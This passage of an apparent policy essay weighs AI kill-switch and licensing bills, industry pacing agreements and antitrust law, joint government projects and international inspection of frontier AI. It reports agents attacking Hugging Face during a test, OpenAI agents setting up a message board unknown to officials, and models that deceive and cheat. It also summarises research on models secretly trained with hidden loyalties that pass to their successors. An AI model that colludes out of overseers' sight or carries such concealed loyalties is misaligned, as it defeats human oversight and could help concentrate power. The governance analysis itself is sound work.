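The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year,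 so a new model could be exempt in its first months unless the rules count it as part of an older product.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump still favours "self-policing" by the industry.

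### The argument for licensing

A licensing system would forbid a company from releasing a frontier model until the government had approved it. An earlier Senate bill went almost this far. It would have banned the deployment of advanced systems whose developers had not complied with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress.wiki. The argument has four premises:

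1. Some frontier models could cause enormous harm that nobody can undo after release.
2. A developer gains from releasing early but bears only part of the cost of a disaster, so it will sometimes take risks that the public wouldn't accept.
3. Tests before release can identify dangerous models often enough to be useful.
4. Officials with a veto would make better decisions than the companies make on their own.

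The first two are fairly strong. Ball and Anthropic both criticised the government's actions in June, but they accept that the most capable models may be catastrophically dangerous. The third is only partly true. Anthropic says that American officials, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The government still recalled the model over a jailbreak. A government that licenses models at launch would therefore also need the power to recall them.

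The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and the officials' shifting demands in June 2026 are the main evidence against it. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress write proper standards and a defined procedure. A law could list the dangers that justify a refusal, require officials to give written reasons and let the company appeal to a court. Officials would still have some discretion, because tests go out of date quickly. Ball thought a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September, so Congress would have to let an agency keep updating the standard.

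Favouritism is a greater danger when there are few developers, since any decision about one helps or hurts all its rivals. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. Rozenshtein also cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the government restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and it had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before ordering it to, so the episode looks less like pure favouritism than it did at first. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government veto based on third-party assessments, with protections against political bias. Applying the same tests to every model above a threshold would also help, since officials would have to explain any difference in treatment.

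Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. The June order's hacking test is classified, and there are good reasons to hide some of it, since a published test could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to pass it. But officials could publish the topics it covers and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. Hatheway would go further and have independent research institutes test models on data privacy and reliable information as well as national security, and publish their methods and results.

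Companies object most to delay. Ball points out that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period is 120 days, an 18-day suspension uses up 15% of it and a 60-day review uses up half. The loss is smaller if every American developer has to wait, but foreign and open-weight developers would still be catching up. Ball also argues that developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, and a long review would postpone that learning. A fixed deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill limits the delay. Developers could reduce it further by giving testers access during training, so that testers could do much of the review before the model is finished.

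## Agreements among competitors to slow down

Government review delays one model at a time. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers backed a broader approach called pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he did not want to halt training or technical progress.

A slowdown can come about in several ways:

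- **Slowing alone.** A company delays its own work and asks nothing of its rivals. Anthropic did this when it postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January.
- **Exchanging safety information.** Companies warn each other about dangerous flaws, but each still decides for itself when to train and release.
- **Agreeing to delay.** Competitors promise one another to wait, for example by not starting a larger training run before a set date.
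- **A rule for everyone.** The law imposes the same wait on every developer, including those that object.

Under American law, a company can slow down on its own, but competitors who promise each other to slow down may be committing a crime. Some statements are hard to classify. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so too. If a rival published a matching statement, a court might have to decide whether the two had made an agreement.

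*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. The pause could be voluntary, agreed among developers or required by law. In another version, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. A company could then have to stop because of a rival's model, which makes sense only if the company's own models are likely to gain the same capability soon.

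### From an open letter to a plan

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed the letter, which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

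The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. About six weeks later, Amodei argued that it had become necessary. His case has four premises:

1. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies now use AI to help build the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement.
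2. A group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.
3. Developers could use extra time to make their models much safer.
4. Competition pushes every company to go faster, so companies need to coordinate to gain that time without losing their position.

METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the first premise, at least for one company. The second is plausible, but Amodei also puts a date on it, worrying that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast.

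Amodei has changed his mind about the third premise. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on safety.

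Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators and ends with agreement between states. In between, companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests how such a limit might work: a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. Companies could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate, but laws take time to pass, so he wants voluntary standards in the meantime.

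Any such limit needs something to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the company could tell the two apart, which is why Amodei puts them first. Even they could check a waiting period much more easily than a limit on the rate of improvement.

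Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model.

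Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that humans can't control.

### Sacks's answer: go ahead

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied to Amodei and Altman the next day. In a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and their lead is growing, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission. He added that they have commercial reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. If they refuse to slow down until they get the regulations they want, he wrote, people will know it was a bid for regulatory capture.

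Sacks is right that no law requires a company to train its next model as fast as it can. His description of the frontier is more doubtful, since Epoch AI's scores from May put Google and Meta about level with Anthropic. He also insists that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need antitrust law suspended, but he tells them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to "agree not to build it", and antitrust law might prohibit such an agreement.

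### Two companies and a third behind them

Whether the leaders would slow down without an agreement depends on their incentives. Suppose companies A and B compete for a prize worth 10 points. If both race or neither does, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that races also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which A and B would each lose 20 points. The added risk from each racer therefore lowers each company's expected score by 2 points.

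| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores 1 point more by racing than by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 5 if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports Amodei's fourth premise.

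Sacks's point about lawsuits and customers changes the payoffs in the table. If a company that races expects to lose an extra L from lawsuits and departing customers, it gains 1 − L by racing. If L is greater than 1, each company slows down without any agreement. L might be large enough to make companies fix unreliable products, but it is less likely to deter them from risking a catastrophe, because courts can't collect more than a company is worth.

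Caution could also help companies hire. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei wrote that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies often become interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

The payoffs can change if there is a third company, C, which is four months behind and does not slow down. If A and B stop for three months, C is still behind and the payoffs in the table stay the same. If they stop for four months, C catches up, the three companies split the prize, and C adds its own risk of disaster, which leaves A and B with about 1.3 points each (10/3 − 2). If A and B wait so long that C overtakes them and their share of the prize falls to 1 point each, they end up with −1 each, which is worse than if both had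 raced.

The lead over C therefore limits how much time A and B can gain. Going at half speed would still delay them by only four months in total, because they would stay ahead for eight months instead of four but make four months' progress in that time. If C relies on copying the leaders, it might slow down too, and A and B could then gain more time.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the US frontier developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By those estimates, an agreement between only OpenAI and Anthropic might gain a few months, and one covering every American developer perhaps six to 12. Neither would reliably provide the "extra year or two" he hopes for, which is a serious problem for his plan. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China,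 which could extend the US lead.

A second way to deal with C is to change its incentives. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. By the newspaper's account, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it has fewer chips. If that is right, telling C about dangerous incidents could help more than hiding them.

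Events in late 2026 support both sides. Anthropic delayed its pretraining by at least six weeks and barred new models that advance the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days. Sacks can cite this as proof that a leader can slow down alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Those releases show that one company's caution doesn't slow the whole industry, but they aren't evidence that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay, which was not announced until November 30.

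### Why antitrust law is suspicious

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains someone, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight explains that they use two main tests:

- **Per se illegality.** Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, are illegal whatever their effects.
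- **The rule of reason.** For most other agreements, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

A promise to delay better models could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, because customers would get worse products for longer. Executives who break that law can go to prison, and victims can sue for three times their losses.

Agreements to delay technology have done harm. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain their development. A broad agreement to slow AI could also delay improvements that make models safer.

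The law applies only if there is an agreement, so a company may watch a rival slow down and independently decide to do the same. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because courts generally protect joint petitions to government.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (*Buist v. Anthropic*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case relies on public statements and press reports. The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

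The plaintiffs' weak point is that supporting a proposal doesn't commit a company to any particular delay. Their case would be much stronger if they found evidence that executives had privately agreed on dates or training limits.

### The engineers' safety defence

American courts have heard a safety argument like Amodei's before. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, which could make buildings and bridges dangerous.

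In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule when it passed the Sherman Act, so an industry that needs an exception has to ask Congress for one.

A good cause doesn't change this. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had jointly refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees, even though higher fees might have improved the defence those clients received.

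An AI company could argue that its situation is different because the engineers' rule concerned price, and because most of the people harmed by an AI catastrophe would not be the company's customers. But the Court would probably give the same answer, because it is for legislators to decide how much competition to give up for public safety. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement whose sole purpose was to restrict output. It thinks companies would be in a much better position if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

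### What competitors can share

*AI & Antitrust* (Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, 2021), written before frontier models were a commercial business on today's scale, examines how some of the cooperation that safety researchers recommend may conflict with competition law. The legal risk depends on exactly what the companies share or promise.

Telling competitors about a jailbreak and how to block it carries relatively little antitrust risk, because it helps every company improve its product. The same is usually true of sharing test methods, accounts of past incidents and joint research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without agreeing to delay anything. Sharing release dates, prices or plans for the next training run is far riskier, since a company that knows its rival will wait has less reason to hurry.

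The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already lets companies share safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. A warning about a new capability can also reveal a company's product plans, which an independent body could remove before passing the warning on.

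Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was more confident in September that the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. He confirmed that they had been talking for weeks. They were reportedly also planning an industry standards body.

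### Permission in advance

A company can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement before it begins. The department then states in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to sue. In April 2020, it used this procedure to let medical suppliers cooperate on getting protective equipment to hospitals. AI companies could use the same procedure for a plan to share test results. But the letter wouldn't stop a state or private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing.

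General guidance would help companies that don't want to submit every plan. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Lawfare has published a proposal that the agencies restore and update the guidelines and make clear that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Only Congress could reliably protect an agreement to delay. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it does not make an agreement to delay legal.

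The Defense Production Act is a possible model for agreements among AI companies to slow down. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Officials chair the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreements expire after five years unless officials renew them. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI, so Congress might prefer to write a similar law for AI.

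The politics were unfavourable to such agreements in late 2026. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety talks Lehane had described. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies feared that even a limited waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

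### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. But it allows an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no more restrictions than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

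European law therefore gives companies an argument that the American engineers didn't have. In 1999 the European Commission approved a pact among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. The pact reduced choice, but buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit.

The Commission is much harsher when companies hold back useful technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies would have to show that their pact had benefits like those of the washing-machine agreement, which would be difficult if the main benefit was avoiding a disaster whose probability nobody can calculate.

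*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) argues that developers have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. This is mostly right because companies normally have to assess their own agreements, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Agreements to slow down are most workable when there are few companies, newcomers face high costs and each company can check that the others are complying. Those are also the best conditions for a cartel. The American Conservative points out that American railways once pushed for published freight rates, which exposed any company that secretly undercut the agreed price. Embedded evaluators could likewise expose any AI developer that broke a cartel's agreement.

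The companies could save money too. If a pact let Anthropic postpone even a tenth of its recent spending on compute and infrastructure, the company would save about $1 billion a quarter without fear of a rival pulling ahead. Il Foglio also suspects Anthropic of trying to raise its rivals' costs by having the law require what Anthropic already does. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, before publishing the essay, Amodei answered similar suspicions by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

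Neither side can prove what the companies' motives are, so the terms of an agreement are a better guide.

| Term | What it would require | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public standards | Anyone can read what triggers a delay and what ends it | Safety becoming a pretext for holding back products |
| Government supervision | Officials attend the meetings and decide when the delay ends | Private deals on prices, customers or release dates |
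| Expiry dates | The delay lapses unless officials renew it on new evidence | An emergency measure becoming permanent protection |
| Open entry | Newcomers can reach the frontier on the same terms | The leaders freezing their own positions |

A secret promise among three chief executives to delay their next models would fail all four tests. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would do much better on them. It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Congress would have to publish the rule and could add an expiry date.

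Supervision creates its own risk. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. The government's shifting demands over Fable 5 in June make this a serious objection. A pacing law would need to require written reasons for decisions and allow appeals, as a licensing law would.

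Open entry is harder to achieve, because it depends on what the rule limits. If each company could use only a fixed percentage more compute than last year, the largest would stay the largest. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would mainly slow the leaders and let others catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. But as the case of company C shows, the delay stops helping once a developer that isn't bound by it reaches the frontier. Congress could apply the rule to every American company that reaches the frontier, but not to a developer in China.

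## Shared projects and international bodies

Overseeing developers in several countries requires governments to cooperate. Some proposals would merge frontier development into a single project under public control, which would deliberately increase concentration. Others would leave development where it is and have an international body assess the science, set standards or inspect data centres. Such a body would build no models and would have to work with the existing concentration.

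### Four linked institutions

Belfield combines both approaches in a plan with four institutions:

- **National regulation.** Each government applies the compute-based rules described earlier.
- **An International AI Agency.** The agency develops common safeguards, monitors whether countries keep to them and helps to spread the benefits of AI.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that does not meet the agency's safeguards.
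- **An allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together.

The partnership would start with a pilot. Member governments would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large cluster and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would pay for a bigger cluster, and decide again every year or two. Private developers would eventually join. They could still legally train frontier models alone, but chipmakers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to no one else. Users would reach the models over the internet or through licensed organisations in each member country.

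People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison, because frontier AI has military uses and the members would not let their adversaries join. The United States leads the F-35 programme, while allies share the cost and get access that reflects what they paid. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

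He ranks the partnership against two alternatives, with 1 as the best score:

| Quality | Private companies | One national project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

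These ranks are judgements rather than measurements. A purely national project ranks last on three of the seven qualities, so a project with allies would improve on it there only if the allies made a real difference. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and only notify or consult its partners, who could complain or leave but not vote.

Events since he wrote in 2024 have weakened the plan. He thought governments might need to share costs that few companies could bear, but the leading companies have so far paid for their compute without government help. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it made no exception for allies.

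### Safety rules for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every intellectual task. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many experts she interviewed, who they were or what she asked, so readers cannot tell how many would support each proposal.

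She recommends seven safety features:

- **Reporting.** Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
- **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but a longer pause needs approval from increasingly senior people.
- **A board.** Congress gives a board of technical experts binding power over new training runs and the internal use of new models.
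- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether staff follow the safety rules, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
- **Crisis planning.** A separate office tracks rival countries' progress and prepares for events such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup.
- **Verification.** Researchers develop ways for countries to check one another's compliance with a future agreement.
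- **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how much they may speed up the work.

Before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a model internally, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the step is acceptably safe. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a convincing one for models much more capable than today's. If the board followed its own rules, it would probably have to stop the project at some point. A president who had created the project to beat China might find that hard to accept.

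### The case for one project

Supporters of a single project can make three main arguments. First, intelligence agencies could protect it better than companies protect themselves. When Belfield wrote, no company had security likely to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, let alone a hostile state. Second, a single project would end the race between American companies, so it could pause without losing customers to a rival. Third, responsibility would be clearer, because one leader would answer for all frontier development.

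Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, casts doubt on the first two. A single project would be easier to defend but also a more tempting target. China might attack it earlier and with greater resources, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China.

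The domestic race might not disappear either, since teams inside the project could compete for chips and promotion. Regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also does some good by giving companies a reason to examine one another's models and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might get further ahead and then have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China could pool its own chips in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to win a race would also find a pause harder to defend.

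Clear responsibility is valuable, but a government that runs the only frontier developer cannot oversee it from outside. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. A shared AI project would combine the same two jobs unless another body, with its own staff and legal powers, could overrule it.

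Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it is very uncertain. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run by several governments, though most of the series comes from a line of research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Concentrated power worries Forethought because even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry them out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need, and describes three ways in which it would make a coup easier:

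- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, including orders that people would have refused.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a project trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve the public. That model then helps to build its successors and passes the hidden loyalty on, until one of them controls weapons or government systems.
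- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs the help of n people, and each has an independent chance r of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does so is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each participant independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, a plot that needs 100 people escapes exposure only about 0.6% of the time, while one that needs five escapes 77% of the time. Real people aren't independent, since one person's courage or fear can spread to others, but plots that need fewer people are clearly more likely to escape exposure. Automation therefore makes exposure less likely, because it cuts the number of people who have to agree.

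A single project would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice a hidden loyalty in its models. With several companies, researchers at one might find a hidden loyalty in another's model, and they would have good reason to publish it. If everyone with the necessary skill worked for one project, they would all answer to the same leaders. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor would be offering better ones. The gap between the models available to its leaders and those available to everyone else could then widen.

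All of this assumes AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and coups that rely on AI with open or secret loyalties also require governments and armies to put AI in important positions. Researchers have trained models with hidden behaviour, but those models are far from able to seize a country. Forethought thinks a chief executive or head of state could still attempt a coup even if development were spread across several companies. The likelihood of such a coup is very uncertain, but a successful one might be impossible to reverse.

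Forethought recommends that governments avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and that they design any such project to resist a coup. Independent groups would audit models for secret loyalties, several organisations would have access to the strongest models, and armies would buy AI from more than one supplier. These safeguards would be easier to abolish quietly than competition between separate companies, because only a law or a contract would keep them in place and the project's leaders might be powerful enough to ignore both.

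### What international bodies can compel

International bodies that leave development where it is do four different jobs, and only the first two have working examples for frontier AI.

| Job | Example | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | UN scientific panel; International AI Safety Report | Nothing |
| Coordinate national testers | Network of national institutes | Nothing, though a member may have powers at home |
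| Certify countries | Proposed International AI Organisation | Nothing directly, but other countries could refuse to trade |
| Inspect projects | Proposed International AI Agency | Access to sites in countries that have agreed to it |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. It summarises research for governments but cannot tell them what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The International AI Safety Report, a similar effort led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UN panel answers to every member state, which gives countries without AI companies a stronger claim to be heard. Neither body can demand a company's records, so the UN panel's warning about the OpenAI incident had to rely on what others had disclosed.

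The network of national institutes has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Since late 2025 it has called itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together and compared methods. Belfield suggests that they could also specialise, with one studying biological risks and another studying models' internal workings. If they agreed on the best way to run a test and each adopted it at home, they would create an international standard without a treaty. But each institute can share only what it is allowed to see and disclose. When the White House stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments, network membership gave the other institutes no right to them.

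In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries by checking whether they regulate their developers properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits national aviation authorities rather than individual airlines, and the United States can stop airlines from a country with poor oversight from adding American routes. Certified countries could likewise refuse to sell chips to countries that failed certification, or to buy AI services from them.

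This would be cheaper and less intrusive than inspecting companies, but a certifier would mostly learn what the national regulator already knew. A certifier would probably have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up, because American officials didn't know about it either.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Proposals for an inspectorate usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium, take samples and install cameras. Its board can report a country it finds in breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot shut down a reactor itself.

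Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with nuclear oversight. The first is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and he replies that shared testing could supply the evidence for an agreement. The second is that AI is intangible, and he replies that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of visible equipment. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and he replies that it is a success according to most assessments. He adds that inspectors would have fewer suppliers to watch than in nuclear trade. Each type of restricted nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers, while many stages of the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

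His answer about equipment is only partly convincing. Uranium enriched for a bomb differs physically from uranium enriched for a power station, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was allowed. They would need monitoring built into the chips or access to the developer's records. The attack on Hugging Face came from models running in a test, so an inspector counting chips would have noticed nothing unusual.

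Unlike stealing uranium, which reduces the stock, copying an AI model leaves the original untouched. The compute needed to reach a given AI capability also falls every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI inspections may be political, because an AI inspectorate would have to inspect the strongest countries most closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption would miss almost everything important, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China.

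Those countries also have trade secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for the same reason. Belfield would limit early visits to checking that nobody had tampered with monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips. Even modest rules may take years to agree on. The IAEA's model inspection agreement was completed about thirteen years after the agency's founding.

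Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first because of espionage fears and the dispute over chip exports. The Secure Chips Agreement would let China buy advanced chips again if it accepted the safeguards. But an agency made up only of American allies could not reassure its members about Chinese models or reassure China about American models.

### Countries without frontier developers

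Most countries have no frontier developer and little to bargain with, but a few control resources that developers need. The chip supply chain depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Belfield adds that Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have energy for data centres.

These countries could threaten to build a shared project without the United States. Belfield cites a reported European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He considers the threat only partly credible, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. The European Union's market gives it more practical leverage, because developers that want to sell there must obey its AI Act.

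Poorer countries have less leverage. Belfield compares their position with biodiversity agreements, which let countries that provide plants or other genetic resources claim part of the benefits. People in every country have written text that developers use for training, but developers have already copied much of it, so poorer countries can hardly threaten to withhold it. Their cooperation against misuse may give them more leverage. A criminal can use a stolen or open model from anywhere, so rich countries have a direct interest in helping other countries stop misuse.

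Governments without frontier developers want several kinds of access:

- **Early warning.** They need to know about a new hacking ability in time to protect hospitals and power stations, which few could do when Anthropic chose who would see Mythos Preview.
- **Reliable use.** A service that runs on American servers can disappear overnight, as Anthropic's customers abroad found in June 2026.
- **Computing power.** Before the 2025 Paris summit, a French government commission proposed a levy-like "1% AI" scheme to help fund computing in developing countries.
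- **A say in the rules.** They will live with the consequences of frontier AI even if they never build it.

These countries can use open-weight models reliably without anyone's permission, but those models are not at the frontier. Under Belfield's partnership, licensed organisations in member countries could hold copies of the newest models, and Washington would find it harder to switch those copies off. Each copy would also be another target for thieves, so the United States would probably offer them only to its closest allies. The remaining countries would still depend on a service that somebody else controls.

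### The United States and China

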